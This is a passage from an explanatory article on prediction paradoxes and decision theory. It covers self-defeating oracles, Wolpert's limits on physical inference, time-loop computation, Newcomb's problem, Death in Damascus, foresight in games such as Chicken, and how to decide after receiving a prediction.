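The paradox does refute this combination if the person doing the working out has to be part of the world, but it refutes only the claim about prediction. Everything in the lamp story is deterministic. You could program the oracle, the buttons and the box into a laptop and run the story a thousand times, and each time the oracle would press "green" and the red lamp would light. Since the story is a consistent course of events under deterministic laws, it can't show that such laws are impossible.

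Takács argues that determinism ought to mean predictability, partly because physicists contrast quantum mechanics with a fully predictable world. Defining the word that way doesn't make the future any more open. She also says that unpredictability is necessary for free will but not sufficient. For example, no oracle wired to Ismael's box can predict what it will do, but nobody thinks the box is free.

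Her argument that people can't predict their own decisions also goes too far, because reading a prediction needn't change the decision. She imagines a man called Peter, who reads on a monitor what he is going to decide. She argues that reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer be accurate, and he can never work out his decision in advance. But if the monitor predicts that he will go home at five and he is happy to, the prediction comes true, even though reading it changed his brain.

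Takács also relies on the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who compares the paradox to the halting problem. Gijsbers argues that being outside the world wouldn't help a predictor who follows a step-by-step procedure if something inside could carry out the same procedure and do the opposite. Whether he is right depends on what is being predicted. Someone outside a simulated world who wants to know which lamp lights at noon can run the simulation until noon. The box inside can't copy that run and reverse its result, because the run doesn't end until the box has acted.

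But if the question is whether a machine will ever stop, the outsider may never be able to end the simulation and answer "no". Turing proved that no general procedure can settle such questions, inside the world or outside it. *Physical unknowables* likewise notes that a system can be deterministic and computable at every step, even though no general method answers questions about its behaviour over unlimited time.

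### How much of the world an oracle could know

The oracle in the lamp story has the information it needs. It knows how the box works, and could say which lamp would light if anyone else supplied the prediction. But Ismael argues that no oracle inside the world could have enough information to predict everything, even if nobody were trying to prove it wrong.

In Newton's physics, a list of what has happened up to noon determines what happens a moment later only if the list is complete. A missing object could exert a force that changes the result. An observer can keep adding to the list forever, but no entry shows that the list is complete.

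Relativity makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by earlier events whose influence has had time to reach it. Physicists call the region containing those earlier events the event's past light cone. The lamp's past light cone at noon includes events that the oracle's past light cone at 11:59 does not. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach the Earth, so a burst of radiation that leaves the Sun at 11:51 arrives at about 11:59:20. That is too late to affect the oracle's answer but early enough to damage the box before noon.

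Knowing the Sun's earlier state wouldn't be enough, because something from farther away could have disturbed it since, and no signal of that would have reached the oracle either. The oracle lacks less information as the event approaches, but it never has all of it before the event happens. Ismael concludes that only the state of the whole world determines its future, and that no part of the world can hold that information in advance.

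Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that Ismael sets the standard for knowledge too high. If nobody can know that a list is complete, then nobody can know that the universe contains no gold cube heavier than 100 million kilograms, though we seem to have good reason to think there isn't one. Dorst also imagines a world that is a finite grid, like the one in John Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which squares are filled at each step. If the grid has clearly labelled edges, an inhabitant could perhaps explore all of it and reconstruct its total state at some past moment.

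Dorst objects mainly that the oracle doesn't need to know the total state, because it could guess. Suppose it collects a huge number of facts, stops, and assumes that it has them all. If it happens to be right and calculates correctly, it should predict what the lamp will do, and the paradox returns. Dorst thinks the best explanation of why this can't happen is that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the oracle's failure, rather than rules that already exist and produce the future. Dorst also allows that there may be nothing to explain beyond the situation's logical impossibility.

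A lucky guess wouldn't give the oracle a true answer to announce, however. To work out which lamp will light, it has to work out which button it will press, and that depends on how the calculation ends. So what Rummens and Cuypers showed about the third assumption still holds. The guess does show that Ismael's argument limits what an oracle can guarantee, not what it might get right by luck. The argument still rules out a certain oracle inside a world like ours, because such an oracle needs the guarantee.

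### Limits that don't depend on physics

The light-cone argument depends on relativity, but Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves limits that hold whatever the laws of nature are. He defines a device as anything that someone can set up in different ways and that ends up with a yes-or-no answer. The device can predict a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. This test is lenient, because a device passes even if it gets the right answer by accident.

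Wolpert's first theorem is that no device can predict everything. Suppose that at ten o'clock you ask Laplace's intelligence whether the world at noon will be in one of the states that follow from the intelligence answering "no". It has to answer by eleven. If it answers "yes", the world at noon will be in a state that follows from a "yes", so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the world will be in one of the states you asked about, so that answer is wrong too.

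The results would hold even with infinite computing speed and faster-than-light signals, and even in a small, simple universe. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, adds that they would apply to oracles, "if there can be oracles in our universe". They apply even when the answer comes after the event, so they limit memory and observation as well as prediction. Ismael gives a similar question and also points out the opposite case. An oracle asked "Is your answer to this question yes?" will be right whichever answer it gives, so you can't learn anything about what it knows from its accuracy.

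The second theorem concerns two devices that people can set up independently of each other. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked whether Alice's answer is "yes", and the other, Alice, is asked whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so two independent devices can't each be guaranteed to predict the other. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* concludes that no universe can contain two infallible scientists. Adding a second oracle for the questions the first can't answer correctly doesn't help, because the pair, together with whoever chooses between them, is a larger device that also has a question it can't answer correctly.

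These theorems are very general, but they imply little about any particular forecast. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, states one consequence as the impossibility of building a computer that is sure to process information faster than the universe does. This means that every computer will fail at some task, so no oracle can be right about everything. But the task may be as contrived as the question about noon, so the theorem does not rule out an oracle that is right about eclipses, which astronomers already predict.

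### Time loops

An oracle with certain knowledge of the future is a little like a time machine that brings back messages. Ismael makes this comparison using the philosopher John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into the past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor turns the switch on if it detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires the probe, the probe arrives earlier and the switch stops the rocket from firing it. If the rocket doesn't fire the probe, none arrives, so the switch stays off and the rocket fires it.

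This story has consistent versions, but in all of them something goes wrong, such as a faulty sensor or a jammed rocket. In ordinary physics, you can choose any starting arrangement of working parts and the laws determine what happens next. In a world with time loops, some starting arrangements lead to no possible history, even though each part would work on its own, so we have to add a rule that only consistent arrangements occur. Someone who assumes an oracle whose announced answers always come true needs a similar rule. Whenever anyone connects Ismael's box to the oracle, the box, the wire or the button has to fail.

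In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a model of time loops that doesn't need lucky breakdowns. In his model, the state that enters the loop must match the state that comes out, but it can be a mixture of possibilities. Suppose a binary digit goes round a loop and flips once on each trip. Neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, but an even mixture of the two is, because flipping both halves leaves the mixture unchanged. This resembles the bridge example, where neither yes nor no was a reliable forecast but 56.25% was exactly right. Deutsch showed that his model always has at least one consistent solution.

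In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and John Watrous worked out what a computer could do with such a loop. Suppose an ordinary calculation runs through a series of steps and ends in "yes" or "no". The loop carries a record of one step and a proposed answer. On each trip, the computer advances the record by one step and keeps the proposed answer. If the record shows the last step, the computer instead resets the record to the first step and replaces the proposed answer with the result of the calculation.

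Suppose the calculation has three steps and the result is "yes". A record that starts with the answer "no" changes to "yes" when it passes the last step, and never changes back. So the only mixture that stays the same from one trip to the next is an equal mixture of the three steps, each with the answer "yes". Under Deutsch's consistency rule, the loop therefore contains the correct answer, and the computer can read it after a single trip, however long the calculation would have taken.

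Aaronson and Watrous proved that the computer and its loop can solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, if their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An ordinary computer could solve these same problems with memory limited in the same way, though it might need an astronomically long time. A quantum computer with such a loop could also solve exactly these problems, and neither computer with a loop could solve the halting problem.

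## Choosing when a perfect predictor has already acted

You can't deliberately defy a prediction you never hear, so a sealed prediction avoids the trouble with the lamps. But the predictor may act on the prediction before you choose, and her action may depend on what you are about to do. Decision theorists have argued since 1969 about how you should choose in that position.

### Newcomb's problem

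The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, describe a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor with a superb record put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left that box empty if she expected you to take both. You know all this but not what she predicted, and you want as much money as possible.

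| | She expected you to take one box | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they would be evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever choice you make. People who take one box then win 1,000,000*q* dollars on average, and people who take both win

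(1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*.

Taking one box wins more on average when 2,000,000*q* is more than 1,001,000. This happens when *q* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. Kment calculates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that at 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and nothing you do now can change what went into the box yesterday. If you think there is a chance *c* that the million is in the opaque box, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*c* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*c* + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *c* is. Kment adds a related argument that some people find very persuasive. If you could look inside the opaque box, you would want to take both boxes whatever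 you saw. Since you already know this, you might as well take both without looking.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave as millionaires, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, accepted this but replied that someone who is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for being irrational will make irrational people rich. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks this begs the question, because behaviour that reliably makes people rich seems rational.

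*Two-boxing is irrational* takes the objection further. Once you have decided to take both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty and expect to leave with $1,000. You can't say that you are doing this to get the most money, since you believe that people who take one box get more. You can only say that you will have more than you would have had by taking one box. The paper argues that such a comparison justifies an act only if it gives you some further aim that you can state without a "would have", such as owning more than a million dollars, and here it doesn't. A causal decision theorist can reject that principle, because it seems natural to choose between two things by asking how each would turn out, and one of the answers will always be about something that never happens.

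### Whether certainty changes the answer

If the predictor is certain to be right, two of the four outcomes in the table, $1,001,000 and nothing, never occur. The only possible results are a million dollars for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* makes the same point with an automaton that wants puppies and can open one box or both. A predictor who knows exactly how the automaton works has filled the boxes, so it either opens one and gets three puppies or opens both and gets two. The argument for taking both boxes seems to rely on outcomes that can't happen.

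But the evidential calculation barely changes when *q* reaches 1. If the predictor makes one mistake in a million, taking one box yields $999,999 on average and taking both yields $1,001. If she makes none, the averages are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Someone who takes both boxes in the first case but only one in the second has to explain why removing one error in a million matters so much. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion.

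Gibbard and Harper also thought that infallibility made no difference. They called a predictor infallible if she is in fact always right. Suppose you take both boxes and get $1,000. They held that if you had taken only the opaque box, you would have got nothing, because it was already empty. The predictor would have been wrong in that case, but the case never arose, so she still counts as infallible. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English works this way, since we sometimes say that if one thing had been different, something earlier would have been different too. Someone who insists on eight hours' sleep can truthfully say that if she had got up at six, she would have gone to bed at ten.

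So it matters what "never wrong" means. A predictor might have a perfect record but still be able to make a mistake. Or the past and the laws of nature might fix your choice, and she might have worked it out from them. A bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed and discussed by Kment shows why the second case is harder for causal decision theory. In the bet, you are certain that determinism is true. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and your winnings depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you will keep it down.

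| | The past guarantees that your arm stays down | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| You keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past, and raising your arm pays $9 more than keeping it down in each column, so the usual causal calculation favours raising it. But if you raise it, the past can't have guaranteed that you wouldn't, so you are sure to lose $1. If you keep it down, you are sure to win $1. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down, and it is hard to disagree.

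Kment concludes that you should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond your influence settle what you will do, and causally on the assumption that they don't. If you are unsure which assumption is true, you should take a weighted average of the two assessments. Someone certain that the past fixes her choice would then take one box in Newcomb's problem, and someone certain that it doesn't would take both. This would explain why certainty seems to matter. People who imagine a perfect predictor tend to imagine that their choice is already settled, and on Kment's view the answer depends on that assumption rather than on the predictor's perfect accuracy.

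### Functional decision theory and the division of opinion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the result of a calculation that can happen in more than one place. Two working calculators of the same model will both show 12 for 5 + 7, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who forecasts your choice by modelling your reasoning has, in effect, already done your calculation. Under this theory, you should choose the result that would be best everywhere the calculation is done. If your result is "one box", the predictor got the same result yesterday and put the million in, but if it is "both", she left the box empty. You should therefore take one box.

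Constructor Theory reaches the same answer by supposing that the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the automaton before filling the boxes. The simulated automaton has the same information as the real one, so neither can tell which it is. The simulated choice determines what goes into the boxes, so an automaton that might be the simulation has a good causal reason to open only one box.

Functional and evidential decision theory sometimes lead to different choices. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Quitting would be evidence that you lack the gene, so simple evidential reasoning favours it, even though quitting can't protect you. The gene doesn't contain a copy of your reasoning, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking keeps smoking, as a causal decision theorist would.

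Under functional decision theory, the answer depends on how the predictor works. You should take one box if she models your reasoning closely, but both if she has only noticed that people from your home town usually take one box, because then your calculation plays no part in her prediction. Someone who assumes an oracle without saying how it works has therefore left out the fact needed to apply the theory. There may also be no clear line between a model that repeats your calculation and one that merely tends to give the same answer.

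Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of those who answered this question and were familiar with the problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one. Most of the rest were undecided or held some other view. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one. By contrast, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974 said they would take one box. Those readers were self-selected, so they may not be typical of the public.

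### When both boxes are transparent

Newcomb's problem depends on your not knowing what the predictor did. If both boxes are transparent, you can see whether the million is there and infer the prediction from that. A perfect predictor may then have no correct prediction to make. Whether it has one depends on what you would do if you saw the million and what you would do if you didn't.

| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | Predictions that come true |
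|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | "One" |
| Take both | Take both | "Both" |
| Take one | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |

Someone in the last row acts like a counterpredictive device. The predictor puts the million in when she expects the person to take one box, but the person sees it and takes both. She leaves the box empty when she expects the person to take both, but the person then takes only the empty box. This is odd because it means leaving $1,000 behind, but nothing prevents it.

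The usual repair is to have the predictor predict only whether you would take one box if you saw that it was full, rather than how many boxes you will take. She puts the million in if the answer is yes. That question has a definite answer for each row of the table. People in the first and third rows see the million and take only that box. People in the second row see an empty box, take both and leave with $1,000. The contrary person in the last row also sees an empty box, takes it alone and leaves with nothing. The predictor was right that this person would have taken both boxes after seeing the million, although nobody ever sees it happen.

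The repair requires more information than an oracle of the future can provide. Such an oracle reveals only what will happen, which is that the contrary person takes an empty box. Even a complete record of the future wouldn't show what she would have done with a full one. The predictor needs a model of her that works for situations that never arise.

The repaired problem also separates functional decision theory from evidential decision theory. Once you can see the million, taking the other box as well is no longer evidence that the million is missing, so evidential and causal decision theorists would take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and never shows them a million. A functional decision theorist would take only the box with the million, so the predictor fills it for them.

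### The argument that the problem makes no sense

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. If you had never heard of the predictor, you would obviously take both boxes. So you face the problem only if you believe that she has predicted how many boxes you will take. To describe that belief fully, we have to say in what circumstances you will take the boxes. They must be circumstances in which you believe that she has predicted how many you will take, so we have to describe that belief too, and so on without end. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that, however accurate the predictor is, a full description of the problem would be infinitely long, so nobody could understand it.

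Slezak replies that they noticed something important but misdescribed it. He thinks the regress is a symptom of a circularity that we can understand perfectly well, just as we can understand the sentence "This sentence is false." He imagines a chooser who does the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, and a predictor who expects whatever the chooser does. That is a contradiction, but Newcomb's problem is different because the box is opaque. You don't know what the predictor expects, so you can't reliably do the opposite.

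A better reply is that you can identify a choice by its time and place. You can understand "the number of boxes you will take in this room at noon on Friday" without listing everything you will believe at noon. The predictor may have to take those beliefs into account, but the description of the problem doesn't have to include them. A programmer could build a working version of the game from two finite programs. One would receive the rules and print "one" or "both". The other would run a copy of the first and fill the boxes according to its output.

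Maitzen and Wilson also make their argument about probabilities. Someone who is sure she won't take only the one box can't work out the chance that it is full given that she does. They say that a rational person will be sure she won't unless she already accepts that this chance is high, which she can't do unless she already thinks she might take only that box. But someone who hasn't made up her mind already thinks she might, and she can be unsure what she will do without first settling what is rational.

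Maitzen and Wilson also apply their reasoning to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and conclude, even less plausibly, that nobody genuinely understands this game either. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. A table with four entries is enough to explain the game, and it seems more likely that their argument is mistaken than that everyone who has studied the table has failed to understand it.

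Slezak himself suggests a way to carry out Newcomb's problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before people are aware of deciding to move. A computer could use that signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty just before the subject consciously chose. He offers this to show that it is futile to try to include a prediction of your own behaviour in your deliberations. But if the equipment worked, the problem would be a real situation and so couldn't be contradictory.

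### Death in Damascus

Slezak retells a story by Somerset Maugham in which a servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad and flees to Samarra. Death is surprised to have seen him in Baghdad, because they have an appointment in Samarra that night. Gibbard and Harper made a similar story into a decision problem. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book already lists the day and place, based on an extremely good prediction of where the man would be. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, but he doesn't know which city is in the book.

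Causal reasoning leaves him unable to settle on either city. Whichever one he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that the book names it, so he would be safer in the other. Suppose surviving is worth 1,000 to him, dying is worth 0 and a camel to Aleppo costs 1. If he thinks there is a chance *a* that the book names Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 1,000*a* and leaving for Aleppo is worth 1,000(1 − *a*) − 1. These are equal when *a* is 0.4995. If *a* is higher, he has reason to stay, but *a* falls as he leans towards staying. If it is lower, he has reason to leave, but *a* rises as he leans towards leaving. Some causal decision theorists think he should deliberate until *a* settles at 0.4995.

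In Newcomb's problem the predictor rewards one of the choices, but here each choice is fatal if the predictor foresaw it. An evidential or functional decision theorist would tell the man that Death will be wherever he goes, so he should stay in Damascus and save the money he would spend on a camel.

If the man could toss a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee, he would survive half the time, much as randomising helps Holmes against Moriarty. An oracle that predicted the future with certainty would foresee the result too. Constructor Theory points out that, under quantum physics, no one can perfectly predict a choice based on a suitable quantum measurement. Assuming that Death's book is never wrong therefore means assuming that the man can't choose this way.

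### A player who foresees too much

Perfect foresight can harm the person who has it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Vera and Dan, head straight for each other, and a driver who swerves while the other doesn't loses face. Each driver's payoff ranges from 0 for a crash to 3 for going straight while the other swerves. Vera's payoff comes first.

| | Dan swerves | Dan goes straight |
|---|---|---|
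| Vera swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Vera goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Vera can foresee what Dan will do, and Dan knows it. If he is going to swerve, she will go straight, and he will get 1. If he is going to go straight, she will swerve to avoid a crash, and he will get 3. So he goes straight, and Vera gets 1. If neither driver had foresight, the stable way to randomise in this game would be for each to swerve half the time. Each would then average 1.5, which is half a point more than Vera gets with her foresight.

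The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he finds that it can arise in Chicken and five others of the 78 essentially different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. He also finds that it requires the other player to know about the foresight. If Dan didn't know, and went on swerving half the time, Vera would get 3 when he swerved and 1 when he didn't. Her average of 2 would be better than she could get without foresight, so in this game foresight is worth having only if the other player doesn't know about it.

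The foresight doesn't have to be perfect. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a general method for predictors who are right with probability *p* and always act on their predictions. In this game, Dan averages 3*p* if he goes straight and 2 − *p* if he swerves, so he should go straight whenever *p* is above 50%. If a crash were worth −10 instead of 0, he would need *p* to be above about 86%, because he would be relying on Vera to swerve.

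Brams thought an omniscient player could escape the paradox if the rules let both players keep responding to each other after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the player can't escape it in normal games, where each player makes a single choice. That seems right for Chicken. Vera could do better only by convincing Dan that she had stopped looking or that she wouldn't swerve no matter what she foresaw, and either would change the game.

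In some other games, foresight helps both players. Brams and Kilgour identify eight in which one player can bring about an outcome that is best or second best for each player, if he predicts well enough and his opponent knows how well he predicts. Without prediction, that outcome wouldn't be stable. They use one of these games to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But they chose the game knowing how the crisis had ended, so its fit with the outcome is weak evidence that prediction settled the crisis.

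### When every player foresees everything

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) analyses games in which every player can foresee the whole game, including the other players' reasoning. In one example, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can honour his trust, in which case both get 1, or cheat, in which case she gets 2 and he loses 1.

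Game theorists usually solve such a game by starting from the last move. If Peter trusts Mary, she gains by cheating, so he expects her to cheat and doesn't trust her. Both get 0, although both would have preferred 1. Fourny and colleagues instead look for an outcome that would still happen if everyone had foreseen it.

1. Suppose everyone foresees that Peter will trust Mary and that she will cheat. Peter would then refuse to trust her, so this can't be what happens.
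2. Two outcomes remain. Peter gets 0 if he doesn't trust Mary, and 1 if he trusts her and she honours it.
3. Peter prefers 1, so he trusts her, and she honours his trust.

There is a proof that this method always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome would be better for both players. The proof covers finite games without chance in which two players take turns, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

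The results can differ greatly from the usual ones. In another of their games, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players alternate, each either taking the pot or leaving it to grow. By the usual reasoning, the first player takes the first dollar and ends the game. But suppose everyone foresaw that the second player would take the pot on her first turn. The first player would then have taken his dollar before her turn came, so the prediction would be false. The same reasoning rules out her taking the pot on any later turn, so in a five-dollar game the first player waits and takes all five.

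The obvious objection is that Mary can still cheat. When her turn comes, Peter has already trusted her, and cheating would get her 2 instead of 1. She is like someone who can see the million in Newcomb's transparent box. Fourny and colleagues answer that she treats her choice as one that Peter has foreseen. If she were going to cheat, he wouldn't have trusted her, and she would never have had the chance. They accept both this reasoning and the usual kind as forms of rationality, and compare the first to taking one box and the second to taking both.

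They also suggest that their theory accounts for real behaviour such as keeping promises. But people also keep promises because they care about their reputation, fear being sued or think breaking them is wrong, so keeping promises doesn't show that people reason as Mary does.

The method becomes less reliable when players can't see each other's moves. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) reports that if each player chooses once without seeing the others' choices, at most one outcome would still happen if all the players had foreseen it, and some games have no such outcome.

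## Choosing after being told the outcome

In Newcomb's problem, you choose without hearing the prediction. If an oracle announced the outcome first, choosing would not necessarily be easier. Decision theorists disagree about how to use such news, and some philosophers think that someone who knew the whole future would have nothing left to decide.

### Evidence from a crystal ball

If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident that it will. David Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. Suppose the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but you are still sure that it is fair. Lewis thought your confidence should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant to the next one only as evidence about its chances.

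But if a reliable witness tells you after the toss that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, meaning that once you have it, your confidence no longer has to match the chance, not that you should ignore it.

*Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* imagines a crystal ball that reliably shows the future and, before a coin is tossed, shows it landing heads. You should then be almost certain of heads while still believing that the coin is fair. If the toss is truly random, nobody could work out the result from the present state of the world, so the ball would have to get its information from the toss itself.

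### Betting on a result you already know

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" for knowledge that the future event itself causes. Lewis thought that decisions made with foreknowledge were a much bigger problem for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues that they create no new problems for causal decision theory.

In his simplest case, you can bet on a fair coin. You gain $100 if it lands heads and lose $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle has told you that it will land tails. You shouldn't bet. But a causal decision theorist who works out the effects of betting from the chances alone will ignore the prediction and value the bet at $25 (half of $100 minus half of $50).

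The philosopher Jack Spencer responds that if you know the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is no longer 50%. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50% but is the wrong thing to use when deciding whether to bet. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would say "I would have won", not "I would have had an even chance of winning", because your bet wouldn't have affected the coin. When we imagine choosing differently, we keep fixed whatever our choice doesn't affect. The coin will land tails whether you bet or not, so betting would lose you $50, and refusing is the right choice under causal decision theory.

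Choosing gets harder when your choice affects which event the oracle was describing. Suppose you have to flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. The black coin wins you $90 on heads and loses you $90 on tails, while the white coin pays nothing either way. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

Evidential decision theory tells you to flip the white coin. Given what the oracle said, flipping the black coin means losing $90.

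The causal calculation depends on how likely you think you are to flip the black coin. Call that probability *b*. If you are going to flip the black coin, the oracle saw it land tails, so flipping it will cost you $90. If you are going to flip the white coin, the oracle saw that one land tails and has told you nothing about the black coin. Flipping the black coin would then have been worth ⅔ × 90 − ⅓ × 90 = $30 on average. So its causal value is

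−90*b* + 30(1 − *b*) = 30 − 120*b*.

| Your probability of flipping black | Causal value of black | Evidential value of black | Value of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 | −$90 | $0 |
| 25% | $0 | −$90 | $0 |
| 50% | −$30 | −$90 | $0 |
| 90% | −$78 | −$90 | $0 |

Causal decision theory favours the black coin when *b* is below 25% and the white coin when it is above. If you become confident that you will flip one coin, the theory favours the other. Gallow considers this an old problem, since the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo faced it without any foreknowledge. He thinks advice shouldn't change in this way, but he defends the values behind it. You can see that a friend who flips the black coin has lost $90 she could have kept, and that one who flips the white coin has passed up a good bet.

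But if the oracle is never wrong, the evidential advice looks better. The black coin is a good bet only because it might land heads, and if it did, the oracle would have either said "heads" or been wrong. Everyone who hears "tails" from this oracle and then flips the black coin loses $90. Gallow warns against concluding that the coin will land tails no matter what you do, and he is right that you don't know that, but this doesn't give you a way to win the money.

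In another case, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Evidential decision theory recommends keeping his money. If he values his life ten times as much as his savings, causal decision theory recommends buying the armour when he is more than 20% sure that he will buy it, and keeping his money when he is less sure. So causal decision theory recommends whichever choice he expects to make. Gallow accepts the reasoning on both sides. If the pauper goes without armour, he survives anyway and the armour would have been a waste, but if he buys it, it probably saves his life.

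The pauper also has to consider how often someone who chooses as he does would hear good news. A soldier who never buys armour, whatever the oracle says, has a 10% chance of being told that he will survive, compared with 90% for one who always buys it. As with the transparent boxes, the choice that looks best after the announcement can be part of a policy that makes good news unlikely.

Gallow's remaining case of this kind involves no gamble. Santa has left a toy in one of two parcels, yours or your sister's, and coal in the other. The oracle says that the parcel you will put a sticker on contains the toy. Evidential reasoning favors putting the sticker on your own parcel. Gallow thinks it doesn't matter where you put it, because a sticker can't move a toy. If you could see inside both parcels and your sister offered $90 to have the sticker put on hers, you would think she was wasting her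 money, whichever parcel held the toy.

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) draws a different lesson from such conflicts and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation. According to Gallow, Price would say that putting the sticker on your parcel causes Santa to have put the toy there. That preserves the link between causes and sensible choices, but it implies that a sticker can affect last night's delivery.

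### News about your own choice

Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should take the $100. The prediction doesn't change what either option is worth, and if you take the $1, you have made a bad choice that the oracle predicted.

Gallow compares this to lying in bed when you have an important meeting. You know you will miss it, but only because you know you won't get up, so it would be silly to treat missing it as a reason to stay in bed. If you got up, you would no longer know that you would miss it. He concludes that you shouldn't always take your knowledge for granted while deciding, because some of it may depend on your choosing badly. As you reach for the $100, you should become more and more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misheard it.

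This advice suits Gallow's oracle, which is only generally accurate. An oracle that predicts with certainty could never tell someone who follows the advice that she will take the $1. It could only tell her that she will take the $100, which she could have worked out herself.

The philosopher Reuben Stern disagrees with Gallow about a smoking case. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke if you enjoy it, because the damage will happen anyway. Gallow adds the assumption that you are very confident only smoking blackens lungs. In that case, the damage will happen only if you smoke, and deciding not to smoke is evidence that the oracle was wrong.

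Stern's rule is to compare your options while assuming that the oracle's prediction stays true whichever you choose. In Gallow's example, you again have to choose between $1 and $100, and the oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Under Stern's rule, taking the $1 is just as good as taking the $100, because you assume you will be $100 richer either way. That can't be right, since the only way to become $100 richer is to take the $100.

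### Deciding while certain what you will do

The causal calculation for the two coins used *b*, the probability you assign to flipping the black one. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that you can assign this probability while you are still deciding. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments.

We can usually measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they will bet on it, but one argument is that this doesn't work when the event is their own choice. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee and slightly prefer tea. You would happily pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if you drink coffee, or $90 for one that pays $100, because either way you could then drink coffee and gain $10. If the tickets were for a horse race, buying the first would suggest that you thought the horse had at least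 a 9% chance of winning, and buying the second would suggest at least 90%. Here, buying either ticket shows only that you would drink coffee for $10.

The other argument is that a probability for your own choice would be useless, because it couldn't help you choose.

Rabinowicz thinks that you can predict what you will do while still deliberating about it. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that nobody can coherently do both at once. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments on Levi's side and suggests many uses for the probabilities that deliberators assign to their own choices. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think that Levi's claim has a valid core but that some of the disagreement comes from using terms such as "credence" differently.

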